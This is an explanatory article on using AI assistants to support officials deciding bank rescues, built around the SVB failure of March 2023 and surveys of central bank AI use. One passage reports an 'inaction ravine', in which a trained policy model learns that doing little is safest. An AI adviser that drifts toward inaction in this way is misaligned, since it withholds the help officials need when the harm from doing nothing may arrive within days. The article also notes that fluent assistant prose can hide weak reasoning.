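# AI assistants as decision support for policymakers in financial crises

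## What must officials decide in a financial crisis, and how fast?

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers questions, analyses material and drafts advice for a decision-maker. Most are built on a large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can continue or respond to text, and which can also use tools such as search and program code. An assistant provides decision support when a central bank, finance ministry or deposit insurer uses it but an official keeps the formal power to decide. Such support is hard to provide in a financial crisis because officials commit very large sums within days, sometimes hours, while the facts are still coming in. The decisions officials made in past crises are well documented, but there is little direct evidence about the use of AI assistants in real crises. Much of what people claim about the subject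 rests on experiments with other decisions or on argument alone.

### Runs, fire sales and contagion

A bank takes in money that depositors can withdraw any day and puts most of it into loans and bonds that take years to pay back. This works as long as few people want their cash at the same time. In a bank run, many depositors or other lenders withdraw at once, each fearing that the others will get their money out first.

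A hypothetical bank shows why that fear can be reasonable. It owes depositors $90 and holds $10 in cash and $90 in bonds, so its owners have a cushion of $10. The bonds will repay in full if the bank keeps them, but a buyer today pays only 80 cents on the dollar. If depositors withdraw $30, the bank hands over its cash, sells bonds with a face value of $25 to raise the other $20, and loses $5, which the cushion absorbs. If they withdraw $60, it has to raise $50, so it sells $62.50 of bonds and loses $12.50. That loss exceeds the cushion, and the depositors who waited cannot all get their money back. The cushion runs out at $50 of withdrawals, so whether a depositor should run depends on whether they expect total withdrawals to exceed that amount.

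Economists call a bank illiquid when it owns enough to cover its debts but cannot raise the cash in time at a fair price. They call it insolvent when it owes more than it owns. The textbook advice is to lend to illiquid banks and close insolvent ones. But the invented bank goes from illiquid to insolvent even though its bonds will eventually repay the same amount. Officials who sort banks into the two groups during a run are therefore partly guessing what depositors will do next.

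A fire sale is a forced sale below the price a patient seller would get, and it increases the bank's losses. At 70 cents on the dollar, withdrawals of about $33 are enough to ruin the same bank. Other banks that hold the same bonds see the value of theirs fall, and their depositors start making the same calculation. Contagion is the spread of trouble from one institution to others. It can also happen through unpaid debts between banks, or when depositors leave a bank because it resembles the one that failed.

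### The actions available

The classic response is emergency lending, in which the central bank, as lender of last resort, lends against collateral to institutions that cannot borrow elsewhere. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, does this routinely through its discount window. If the collateral is good, the central bank usually gets its money back, and the borrower does not have to sell its bonds. But if the central bank mistakenly lends to an insolvent bank, the loan pays out the depositors who leave early and increases the loss for everyone else.

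A guarantee is a promise to pay depositors or other lenders if the bank cannot. If people believe it, the run stops and the guarantor may pay very little. If the bank's assets turn out to be bad, the guarantor must cover the shortfall, whatever its size. Deposit insurance is a standing guarantee that normally covers up to $250,000 in the United States.

In an asset purchase, the central bank buys bonds that others are selling off, to stop their price from falling. The Bank of England did this in September 2022, when pension funds had to sell British government bonds quickly. The central bank takes on the risk of further losses, and the purchases may work against its interest-rate policy, as they did in 2022.

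Resolution is the legal process by which an authority takes over a failing bank and sells, restructures or closes it. In the United States, this is the job of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) describes the FDIC's three usual methods. The FDIC can pay insured depositors and liquidate the bank's assets, transfer only the insured deposits and some assets to another bank, or, most commonly, sell a larger part of the business. Shareholders generally lose their investment. Uninsured depositors may also lose money, and news of their losses can start another run.

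Authorities can also broker a sale before a bank fails. Swiss regulators arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to its rival UBS in March 2023 (Kitco, *Fed official tells Congress many to blame for Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2023). The public may pay little at first, but a lone buyer facing a deadline can bargain hard for guarantees, and the merged bank is bigger than either was.

A rescue with public money goes furthest. The state buys shares in the bank or otherwise gives it capital, and the bank stays open. Britain did this with Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008. Taxpayers bear the loss if the bank does not recover.

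All of these can create moral hazard, the extra risk that firms take when they expect to be rescued. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that protecting all deposits can give banks and depositors less reason to manage risk. Officials can easily discount this harm on a crisis weekend because it appears years later and nobody can quantify it, while the harm from doing nothing may appear on Monday.

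### Silicon Valley Bank, 8 to 12 March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, had about $209 billion in assets, and was the 16th largest bank in the United States. It had put much of its deposit money into long-dated bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose. Its unrealised losses grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that 94% of the holding company's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, against an average of 41% at comparable large banks. The FDIC estimates that about 88% of the bank's own deposits were uninsured when it failed.

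This account draws on financial authorities and the testimony of their officials, who had an interest in how the story looked. The preface to the Federal Reserve's review (2023) excludes events after 8 March from its scope, although later chapters give figures for the run. The account of the weekend therefore relies on GAO and on a 29 March hearing, published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *The Federal Regulators' Response to Recent Bank Failures* (2023).

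On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Silvergate, a smaller bank, said the same day that it would wind down. Moody's downgraded SVB after the market closed, according to a timeline by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and some venture capitalists began urging the companies they backed to withdraw their money. SVB's announcement was meant to strengthen the bank, but depositors took it as a sign of distress. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told the Senate in his testimony *Bank Oversight* (2023) that it was ironic that the bank's overdue attempt to repair its balance sheet had set off the run.

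Barr learned from a staff email on Thursday morning that the bank had struggled to raise capital the night before. Meanwhile, the bank was telling supervisors that deposits were stable. At around 3 p.m. in Washington, noon in California, he heard that deposits were leaving, and by evening he knew it was a run. Martin Gruenberg, the FDIC's chairman, first heard of the trouble that evening, when staff came into a meeting. He testified that the FDIC knew that same night that the bank would fail.

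Customers withdrew $42 billion from SVB that Thursday, a quarter of its $166 billion in deposits, and requests for another $100 billion were waiting for Friday. The two sums equal about 85% of deposits. Federal Reserve reviewers cite estimates that Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008 and Wachovia about $10 billion over eight. SVB's one-day outflow was more than thirty times the average daily outflow at either bank.

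Federal Reserve staff worked with the bank through Thursday afternoon and overnight to pledge "as much collateral as humanly possible" to the discount window, Barr told the House committee. He said the obstacle was valuing the collateral and getting it pledged. SVB had not tested its capacity to borrow from the window during 2022 and lacked the necessary arrangements. The reviewers thought better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

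California's regulator closed SVB on Friday morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver, the agent that winds up a failed bank. The FDIC moved the insured deposits into a new institution. Businesses with more than the insured $250,000 in their accounts did not know when they would get the excess or how they would meet payroll. That day, according to FDIC records, several other banks with large uninsured deposits were struggling to meet withdrawals.

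On Saturday the FDIC opened an auction for SVB, with bids due on Sunday afternoon, so buyers had about a day to value one of the largest failed banks in US history. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and other supervisors spent the weekend collecting figures from banks on outflows, remaining cash and which kinds of customers were leaving. Treasury staff spoke to asset managers, venture capital firms and banks in a similar position to SVB, and learned from the regulators that runs had begun at more of these banks.

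By Sunday 12 March, officials had roughly four choices. They could follow the ordinary rules, which meant resolving SVB at the lowest cost to the insurance fund and, very probably, imposing losses on uninsured depositors. They could accept a buyer, if one offered terms that met those rules. They could use an emergency exception to protect every depositor. They could also lend to the rest of the banking system, with or without any of these measures. New York's regulator closed a second bank, Signature, the same day, so officials now had to decide how to handle two failed banks.

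They chose the exception for both banks and a new lending programme for the others. The joint statement came out at about 6:37 p.m., according to Lowenstein Sandler, about 75 hours after Barr heard of the outflows. The FDIC moved an estimated $119 billion of deposits from SVB and $88.6 billion from Signature into bridge banks, which are temporary banks that run the business until a buyer is found. Shareholders lost their investments and senior managers lost their jobs. First Citizens bought most of SVB's business two weeks later. The committee's chairman, Patrick McHenry, put the estimated loss to the insurance fund at $20 billion and asked why a private sale had not happened sooner.

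The lending programme, the Bank Term Funding Program, aimed to prevent fire sales. It let banks borrow for up to a year against the face value of their Treasury and agency bonds. A bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond that would sell for only $85, so it no longer had to sell bonds at a loss to pay its depositors. The Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover possible losses on the loans.

The sequence of events is easier to establish than whether the choice was right. GAO found that outflows from all but the 25 largest banks slowed in the following week and then stabilised. It judged that the FDIC's actions likely helped, but conceded that nobody can observe what would have happened without them. A critic at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, pointed out that First Republic still failed on 1 May, although the exception was supposed to stem contagion. Eleven banks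 had also placed $30 billion with First Republic in mid-March. Its failure shows how little the officials could know on the Sunday about what their decision would achieve, but the exception may still have been useful, since the run might have spread much further without it.

### Whose approval the law required

A 1991 law requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank by the method that costs the insurance fund least, and forbids it to protect uninsured depositors if that adds to the fund's losses. The systemic risk exception lifts this least-cost rule. *Bank Failures* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) lists five statutory requirements for using it. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend it in writing. The Treasury Secretary must then consult the President and determine that the least-cost method would seriously harm the economy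 or financial stability, and that the proposed action would avoid or reduce the harm. In March 2023 both boards voted unanimously to recommend the exception, and the Secretary made a separate determination for each bank. The FDIC must recover any loss through a special charge on the banking industry, and GAO must review each use afterwards.

Congress narrowed the exception in 2010, so that it now applies only to winding up a bank already in receivership. Officials therefore could not use it that Sunday to keep SVB open under its old owners.

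Emergency lending falls under a different statute, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. It normally requires the votes of at least five members of the seven-seat Federal Reserve Board and the prior approval of the Treasury Secretary. Circumstances must be "unusual and exigent", the programme must be open to a broad class of borrowers, and other banks must be unable to supply adequate credit. The terms must protect taxpayers from losses and exclude insolvent borrowers. On 12 March, the day of the announcement, Federal Reserve staff sent their memorandum arguing that the new programme was necessary and appropriate.

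### What the deadline did to the work

Nellie Liang, the Treasury's under secretary for domestic finance, told the House committee that the agencies announced their measures on Sunday evening because it was urgent to reduce uncertainty for Monday morning. Banks would reopen then, and Asian markets would open even earlier, while it was still Sunday in Washington. An analysis finished by Monday lunchtime would have been too late to inform those measures.

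The data were incomplete and often old. Treasury staff studied the banks' balance sheets in regulatory filings dated 31 December, ten weeks before the run. They had to get newer figures by talking to the banks, and those figures could be wrong within hours, as SVB's report of stable deposits on Thursday morning had been. Officials also wanted to know whether company treasurers in other states would move their firms' cash on Monday. That information wasn't in any balance sheet, and it depended partly on what the officials themselves announced.

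Several agencies also had to agree. Two state regulators, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks) each held some of the information or power. Before the board met, FDIC lawyers circulated the draft case for the exception to three other agencies and added their revisions. Staff did this at the end of a week in which some of them had worked through Thursday night. It is reasonable to infer from those hours that tiredness made their judgement worse, though neither GAO nor the witnesses offer a measurement of it.

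Before the rush of the final three days, Federal Reserve supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action against SVB, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The Fed's own reviewers called the approach "too deliberative". Better analysis in those three days could not have made up for that delay, and writing memos faster would not have moved SVB's collateral to the discount window on Thursday night.

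### Three kinds of machine help

People often use "AI" for systems that would do quite different jobs on such a weekend. A predictive model estimates a quantity or a probability. Given a bank's uninsured deposits, its bond losses and yesterday's outflows, it might return a 70% chance that the bank runs out of cash by Friday. Users can check these estimates against what happened if they have enough past cases, but crises are rare.

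An optimising model searches for the action that scores best on a specified objective. The least-cost rule already has this form. The FDIC must choose the method of resolution that costs the insurance fund least, comparing methods in present-value terms with a realistic discount rate and documented assumptions. On 12 March officials judged that the cheapest method would also damage other banks and hurt firms that could not pay their staff. They had no agreed figure for that damage, but the exception to the rule allowed them to act on their judgement anyway. An optimising program with the ordinary statutory objective would have recommended the method they rejected. This is an inference from the structure of the law, since nobody ran such a program, but it implies that the hard part of the decision was choosing the objective.

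An AI assistant drafts advice in ordinary language. It could turn a weekend's worth of bank reports into an options memo, a short paper that sets out the available actions, their effects and a recommendation for the deciding official. It might call a predictive or optimising model as a tool and include the results. Its draft is harder to check than either model's output, because a single page can mix facts, forecasts and value judgements in the same tone. In March 2023, Treasury staff did this work. They analysed the two boards' recommendations, advised the Secretary to invoke the exception, and left the determination to her. An assistant used as decision support would be used at the staff's stage, and the Secretary would still have to sign the determination.

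## What AI do central banks and finance ministries use now?

Central banks mostly use AI to search, summarise and forecast. Almost all have tried generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, and some now offer a chatbot to every employee. But there is no known public case of an authority using an AI assistant to choose between lending, guaranteeing and closing, either in a real crisis or in a tabletop exercise, where officials rehearse with an invented one. The evidence covers central banks and bank supervisors far better than finance ministries, which the main surveys did not sample. This gap is serious because Treasury staff wrote the advice that the Secretary acted on in March 2023.

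### How far adoption has gone

The widest survey comes from the Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central bank statisticians hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 60 jurisdictions, collected between September and November 2024. About 88% of respondents already used generative AI, most often to write text and code, but only about a quarter of AI uses had reached full-scale production. Araujo and colleagues suggest that IT systems can often support only a few pilots and that staff are still learning. Several departments must also agree to a pilot before the whole bank can rely on it.

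Respondents expected the most from AI in cyber security, statistics and research, and less in monetary policy and financial stability. About two thirds of the uses had developed within individual business areas, with no central unit running them. In a crisis, the people writing the options memo might not know that a colleague's tool exists.

The survey is now almost two years old. The trade publication Central Banking has newer figures in *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026). About 26% of 35 supervisory authorities said they used no AI, so roughly 74% did, up from 24% a year earlier. The sample is small, and some of the increase may come from a different set of authorities answering. The 24% doesn't contradict the 88% above, because Central Banking asked only about AI used for supervision.

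Supervisors mostly use these tools for simple jobs. Central Banking's respondents put summarisation first. In *Starting with the basics*, Prenio (2025) found that most of the generative AI applications supervisors were using did basic document processing. Prenio also found that old IT systems, worries about data security and a lack of technical skills hindered the work.

### The ECB's inflation model

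*The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a BIS report to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, sorts central banks' uses of AI into four areas: data collection, monetary policy analysis, payments oversight, and supervision and financial stability. It notes that central banks report "considerable success" with machine learning, though this is the banks' own assessment.

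One of the best-documented systems, from the second area, is a machine-learning model that the European Central Bank (ECB) uses to estimate the risks around its inflation forecast. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model takes in 60 variables on inflation expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions. It produces a range of likely inflation rates for a coming quarter and helps identify the variables behind the result. Since the end of 2022, staff have used it, alongside older models and their own judgement, to prepare monetary policy decisions, which the ECB's Governing Council still makes.

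The model is a quantile regression forest. A decision tree sorts past periods into groups with similar conditions, for example by splitting them first by wage growth and then by the prices firms expect to charge. A forest combines many such trees, each built from a different part of the data. To make a forecast, the program finds the groups that match the present and collects the inflation rates that followed those past periods. An ordinary forest would average these rates, but the quantile version keeps their spread, so it can estimate, say, a 16% chance of inflation below 2.1% and a 16% chance of inflation above 2.9%. If the official projection for that quarter is 2.0%, these estimates suggest that inflation may well turn out higher.

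For the second and fourth quarters of 2025, most or all of the model's range lay above the official projection. Core inflation, which excludes energy and food, was then 0.2 percentage points above that projection. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only four quarters, and ECB staff, including two of the model's developers, wrote it.

The model is also designed for slower decisions than those officials must make during a bank run. Staff produced the forecast for the first quarter of 2025 in October 2024 and updated it in November and January. A standard forest of this kind also can't forecast values outside the range of its training data, which is a handicap when events have no precedent. Officials could use the model to see that inflation risks had shifted, but not to decide which bank to lend to.

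### Tools that find and read documents

Supervisors hold far more examination reports, letters, internal bank files and news than they can read. Prenio notes that they have always looked for tools to get through this text. The Federal Reserve's Language Extraction Engine, LEX, searches millions of files for material relevant to a supervisor's question. According to BIS, it shortens review times, but the report to the G20 gives no figure.

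The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* does not mention LEX by name. It does include a search engine for bank examiners, in use since June 2025, that returns the documents they ask for "in original unaltered form". The search engine may miss a document, but this restriction prevents it from adding invented text, which a language model could do when summarising the same file. BIS expects such errors by language models to become rarer but not to disappear.

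The BIS Innovation Hub, which develops prototypes with central banks, is building an assistant that would do more than search. AISE (AI Supervisor Enhancer) is meant for staff who inspect banks on site. The Hub wants it to extract data from the material inspectors work with, detect patterns and help write the inspection report. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in October 2025 and gave no results, so AISE is so far evidence only of what supervisors want from an assistant.

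Federal Reserve staff have tested a simpler reading tool, a chatbot that retrieved the 20 most relevant passages and wrote an answer from them. Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of AI RAG tools for complex information extraction and data annotation tasks*, asked three professional analysts about the public disclosures of nine large European banks. The questions asked for either a yes or no or an exact sum of money. The analysts answered some by searching the documents themselves and the rest by using the chatbot, whose first reply they had to accept. At least two weeks later they went back to the chatbot questions, and this time they could ask follow-up questions or check the documents.

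Analysts working by hand took four minutes per question on average, and 53% of their answers agreed with those of an earlier research team that had spent much longer on the same documents. Accepting the chatbot's first reply took 0.3 minutes and gave 59% agreement. Asking follow-up questions and checking the answers took 1.2 minutes and gave 66% agreement.

The original research project had 150 questions for each of 29 banks. Botti and colleagues estimate that a first pass would take 290 hours by hand and 87 hours with the more careful use of the chatbot. Split among three analysts, that is about 97 hours each by hand or 29 with the chatbot. Officials had about 75 hours in March 2023, so the time saved could make such a review possible.

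But even with checking, a third of the answers failed to match. The three volunteers timed themselves, and the round with checking always came last, so practice may explain part of its advantage. The language model dated from 2024, and current ones may well do better. More importantly for a crisis, the documents were finished and public. At SVB, the most important figures were Thursday's withdrawals, which were not yet in any document.

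### Chatbots for everyone at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve Board's inventory reports between 1,001 and 5,000 users for chatbots that write first drafts of documents and briefings, and the same range for summaries of long reports. Some of these chatbots are commercial services, and others run inside a government cloud. The inventory gives no detail about individual drafts, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether a briefing to a governor on a troubled bank has ever included text written by a chatbot.

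The Board also describes 38 individual systems. It classifies 16 as deployed, 7 as in pilot use and 15 as in development. It classifies none as "high-impact", which would require it to report on its risk management. Only two of the 38 are generative AI. One transcribes and redacts footage from body cameras worn by the inspector general's agents, and the other answers employees' questions about their benefits. Most of the rest are predictive models or programs that sort text, such as one that rates the tone of banks' earnings calls.

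The 12 regional Reserve Banks have their own shared platform. In a speech on 24 February 2026, Christopher Waller, the Board member who oversees them, described a general-purpose AI tool open to all their employees (Waller (2026), in *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*). Staff use it to identify the main themes in background papers for meetings. Analysts also use AI to compare notes of conversations with businesses and community leaders across regions and periods, and economists then interpret the results.

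Waller specified that the background papers were "non-FOMC" material. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates, and its papers can move markets. He did not explain the restriction, but it suggests that the most sensitive documents stay out of the tool. His evidence for the benefits is anecdotal. One developer told him that work that used to take two days now took two hours, and a colleague used the tool to sort her inbox after a holiday.

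He also said that using AI "is not optional" and that the Reserve Banks are writing basic AI skills into employees' performance goals. Assistants are therefore likely to enter crisis work without a formal decision to use them there. An analyst who routinely summarises long documents with a chatbot will probably want to do the same when a bank is failing.

### How close this comes to a crisis decision

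Some projects address questions that matter in a crisis, but they are unfinished or their developers have tested them only on past cases. The Federal Reserve Board's financial stability division has one entry in the inventory, a model of what financial institutions owe one another, which was still in development. It would produce a risk score and could help officials judge how far one failure might spread. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in 2024 that authorities were exploring generative AI to simulate how rumours on social media might affect deposits during a run, according to a BIS footnote.

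Brazil's central bank has a tool called ADAM that helps supervisors assess whether a bank is solvent. It identifies borrowers for whom the bank has understated likely losses, so that supervisors can make the bank set more money aside. Doing this early may prevent the losses from being discovered during a crisis. ADAM would not show how quickly depositors are withdrawing their money.

*Supervisory screening with large language models*, a BIS bulletin from August 2026, is more relevant to an actual rescue. It presents a procedure that compares prospectuses for Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which are supposed to absorb losses when a bank gets into trouble, with the capital rules and ranks possible differences for a supervisor to check. The developers tried it on anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and the Indian lender Yes Bank, and it picked out differences that later mattered in disputes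 over who should bear the losses. An official about to write off such bonds would want to know about these differences beforehand. However, the developers already knew how the disputes had turned out. Removing the names makes it harder for a language model to draw on what it has read about the two banks, but may not prevent it entirely.

The closest thing to documented use in an emergency predates modern AI assistants. *Suptech tools for prudential supervision and their use during the pandemic* (2021) covers 71 supervisory tools in 20 jurisdictions. More than half of the tools dealt mainly with qualitative data. During Covid-19, supervisors who could not visit banks inspected them remotely and made more use of such tools to assess risks. So authorities do turn to the software they have when they cannot work normally. But replacing inspections over many months is a different task from choosing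 a rescue over a weekend, and the 2021 tools did not draft options for ministers.

### Secret data and rented models

The figures staff collected from banks over the SVB weekend were highly sensitive because a leak could have started another run. An assistant without access to these figures is of limited use to the people writing the memo, and whether it can be given access depends largely on where the model runs.

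A hosted model sends whatever the user types to an outside company's computers, while a locally run model stays on the authority's own machines and may need no internet connection. Three quarters of the central banks surveyed by Araujo and colleagues restricted the use of AI tools, and confidentiality was a major reason. Some blocked outside websites, and others allowed confidential material only in a separate, secure system. About a quarter did not allow external cloud services, and another 39% were only testing them. More than 40% preferred to run AI systems on their own premises.

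Running a model locally has drawbacks. The authority needs powerful computers and people to maintain them, and it generally has to use an open model, one whose developer lets others download it. Araujo and colleagues also warn that strict security can slow systems down and leave staff with fewer tools. Most central banks in the survey used both open and closed models.

For narrow jobs, a local model may be good enough. BIS researchers retrained open models on thousands of central bank speeches and research papers, and accuracy in handling monetary terminology rose from 50–60% to about 90%. These were small models suited to tasks such as classifying the stance of a policy statement, so the result is weak evidence on whether a local model could draft an options memo as well as the best hosted one.

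Hosted models also leave the authority dependent on companies that may change or withdraw them. The chatbot in the experiment by Botti and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service, so it depended on both firms. Waller prefers vendor platforms because they keep improving without the Federal Reserve having to maintain them, which is a reasonable argument for everyday work. In a crisis, though, availability on a particular weekend matters more than steady improvement over a year. After its launch in June 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, far longer than officials had in March 2023.

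A system that lets staff switch to another company's model reduces this risk, and Araujo and colleagues recommend building from interchangeable parts. The replacement may answer the same request differently, so staff would need to test it beforehand. A local model is a more reliable fallback because no vendor can switch it off remotely. If all the agencies involved rent the same hosted model, they could lose access at the same time, and its errors may affect all of them while it is working.

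## What could an AI assistant do in the hours before a decision?

Between the first reports of a run and the public statement, staff must merge what several authorities know, map who would lose money if a bank failed, find precedents and check the legal powers. They then draft an options memo, estimate each option's effects, argue against the one their superiors favour, and prepare the announcement. An assistant could help with each task. Financial authorities have published some evidence on the first two. For the others, most of the evidence comes from tests on software and AI research, or from argument alone.

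### How long a task current systems can finish

Staff could give an AI assistant the whole weekend's work and wait for a memo, or hand over small pieces and check each one. The choice depends on how reliably AI systems complete long tasks. The best-known measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates an AI system's chance of success to this human working time. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

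In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. If users need the system to succeed four times in five, the horizon is much shorter, about 4 hours according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, it dropped from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The estimates are also very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

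Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software. Both points matter here. A memo with an even chance of being wrong is useless to an official who can't tell whether it is. METR scores its tasks automatically, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that they involve no other parties and that few of them carry a penalty for mistakes. A bank rescue involves several agencies, and a mistake can have severe consequences. METR also times people who are new to the project, so a Treasury official who knows the banks might need far less than four hours for a "four-hour" task.

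METR published results on a wider set of tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports second-hand that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, but notes that models still fall short of people on work that needs judgement.

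OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March (TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and all the tasks came from the AI companies' own research rather than financial policy. Still, it makes sense to give an assistant work in pieces that a person could do in less than an hour, and to check each piece before the next begins.

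### Merging the reports

The assistant would first put every incoming figure into one table, with the bank, the amount, the time it refers to and a link to the source, and flag figures that conflict. Some figures that appear to conflict are both correct. Official sources put the uninsured share of SVB's deposits at both 94% and about 88%, because the first figure covers the holding company and the second covers the bank itself. Averaging them would give a figure that is wrong for both.

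Authorities have tested parts of this job. BIS describes Project Ellipse, which matches companies named in news reports with those on supervisors' watchlists and alerts supervisors to relevant articles. Early results suggest it finds problems sooner than the usual channels. Central banks also look for likely reporting errors with isolation forests, programs that flag data points that are easy to separate from the rest. Experts then review the flagged data. These results come from routine supervision, where a late correction does less harm than during a run.

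A person must open the source of every figure that the decision depends on and confirm which institution the figure describes and how old it is. Analysts in the Federal Reserve's chatbot experiment needed 1.2 minutes per question, and at that rate one person would take two hours to check 100 figures. Checking still left many mismatches in that experiment, so two people should separately check the dozen most important figures and phone the bank if a figure is old.

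The Federal Reserve timed its analysts, but the checking times for the other jobs are rough estimates based on how much there is to read.

### Mapping exposures

An assistant could combine banks' reports into a map of exposures, which are what each institution stands to lose if another fails. It could then use a separate program to calculate which institutions would be in trouble after a given failure. But each authority holds only some of the data.

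Project Aurora, a BIS test of methods for detecting money laundering, shows how pooling data can help. Bank A sees money go to Bank B, and Bank B sees money go to Bank C, but only the combined records show the whole chain. According to BIS, the combined analysis found up to three times as many complex laundering cases as conventional rules did, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. The project encrypted the pooled data and tested a method that left the records in their own countries. Authorities could use similar methods to map exposures without showing one another every account. But Aurora used artificial data, and authorities could not negotiate the legal agreements for a real version in the hours before a decision.

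Staff can check the map by calling the banks to confirm the largest exposures. At 15 minutes each, ten calls take two and a half hours, or less if staff divide them. Someone must also ask what the map leaves out. Even a complete map of debts between banks would not have shown the risk of runs in March 2023 on banks that merely resembled SVB.

### Finding precedents and checking legal powers

An assistant could search past interventions for precedents and return a short list with each rescue's terms, outcome and differences from the present case. The Federal Reserve's search tools can find relevant passages in millions of supervisory files, but deciding which case is comparable is harder. Washington Mutual resembles SVB in some ways, but its depositors withdrew their money more slowly, which makes it a weaker precedent. A person should read the original account of each case and look for cases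 that the search missed, especially rescues that went badly. Checking four precedents at half an hour each would take two hours.

The legal check compares each proposed action with the conditions in the statute. If someone had suggested using the systemic risk exception to keep SVB open under its old owners, a good assistant would have quoted the 2010 restriction and marked the option as unavailable. For an available option, it would list the votes and signatures still needed.

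Two BIS projects come close to this. One is the procedure, tested on past disputes, that compared bond prospectuses with capital rules. The other is Project Raven, which the BIS says reads banks' cyber security documents and answers questions such as whether a bank has a policy on reporting data breaches. Both involve finding a clause and comparing it with a requirement, but neither shows that a system can judge whether closing a bank would seriously harm financial stability.

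A lawyer must check that the assistant has quoted the current text and has not left out any conditions. This might take an hour or two for a familiar statute, but it could take all night for a new lending programme. The check is worth the time, because a mistake found on Sunday evening could rule out the option everyone has been planning around.

### Drafting the options memo

Once staff have checked the inputs, an assistant can write the memo quickly. It can also revise the memo when a number changes, which may be more useful during a run.

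OpenAI estimated a success rate of 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis between August and October 2026, according to TechRadar. This evidence is indirect, but if it carries over to policy work, an assistant's writing will tend to be better than the reasoning behind it. Readers may then trust weak reasoning because it is written clearly and confidently. OpenAI also found that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took substantial effort to correct.

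The person checking the memo should mark each sentence as a fact, a forecast or a value judgement. Facts need a source, forecasts need a stated basis, and value judgements should be visible to the official who will make them. A claim such as "deposits have stabilised" may rest only on the bank's own report, as it would have at SVB. The checker should also check that the options include doing nothing. Checking a three-page memo with 40 factual claims would take about 50 minutes at the speed measured by the Federal Reserve, and a senior official would still need to read the whole memo.

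### Estimating outcomes

A language model can write a convincing forecast without calculating anything. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) addresses this problem by connecting a small language model to six simulated economies. At each turn, the model reads the state of the economy and chooses a policy, such as a change in interest rates. The simulator then calculates the next period and returns a score, so the training rewards simulated results rather than good prose.

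Dubey and colleagues also describe an "inaction ravine". The downsides of acting appear at once, while the benefits may take several quarters, so a system in training can learn that doing little is safest. This could be a serious flaw in a system that advises on rescues, but none of the six simulators includes a bank rescue among its policies. The paper also warns against treating simulators as an oracle for the real economy.

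Forecasting works best with long historical records. BIS reports that general-purpose models can predict economic time series about as accurately as specialised ones, with little or no extra training. That is useful for inflation or output, but there is no comparable record for estimating the probability that a bank run will spread. To decide on a rescue, officials would need a model that represents banks, their debts to one another and the government's choices.

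### A model of when to rescue a bank

*An AI approach for managing financial systemic risk via bank bailouts* (Petrone, Rodosthenous and Latora, 2022) models a crisis as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe repeated choices under uncertainty. At each step the government sees the state of the system and picks an action, and the next state depends on both that action and chance. The aim is to find the best policy, meaning a rule that gives the right action for every state.

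The state includes each bank's total assets W, its capital E, its probability of default, its exposures to the other banks and the amount J that the government has already invested in it. It also records which banks have failed and how many steps remain. The available actions are to buy shares in one or more banks or to do nothing. If a bank fails, every bank exposed to it loses capital and becomes more likely to fail too. The probability of default in each step comes from a formula by the economist Robert Merton:

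PD = 1 − Φ( [ln(W / (W − E)) + μ − σ²/2] / σ )

Here W − E is what the bank owes, μ is the expected growth of its assets and σ is their volatility. The normal distribution function Φ converts the result into a probability. More capital lowers the probability, but never below 0.021%, because some disasters would cause even a well-funded bank to fail.

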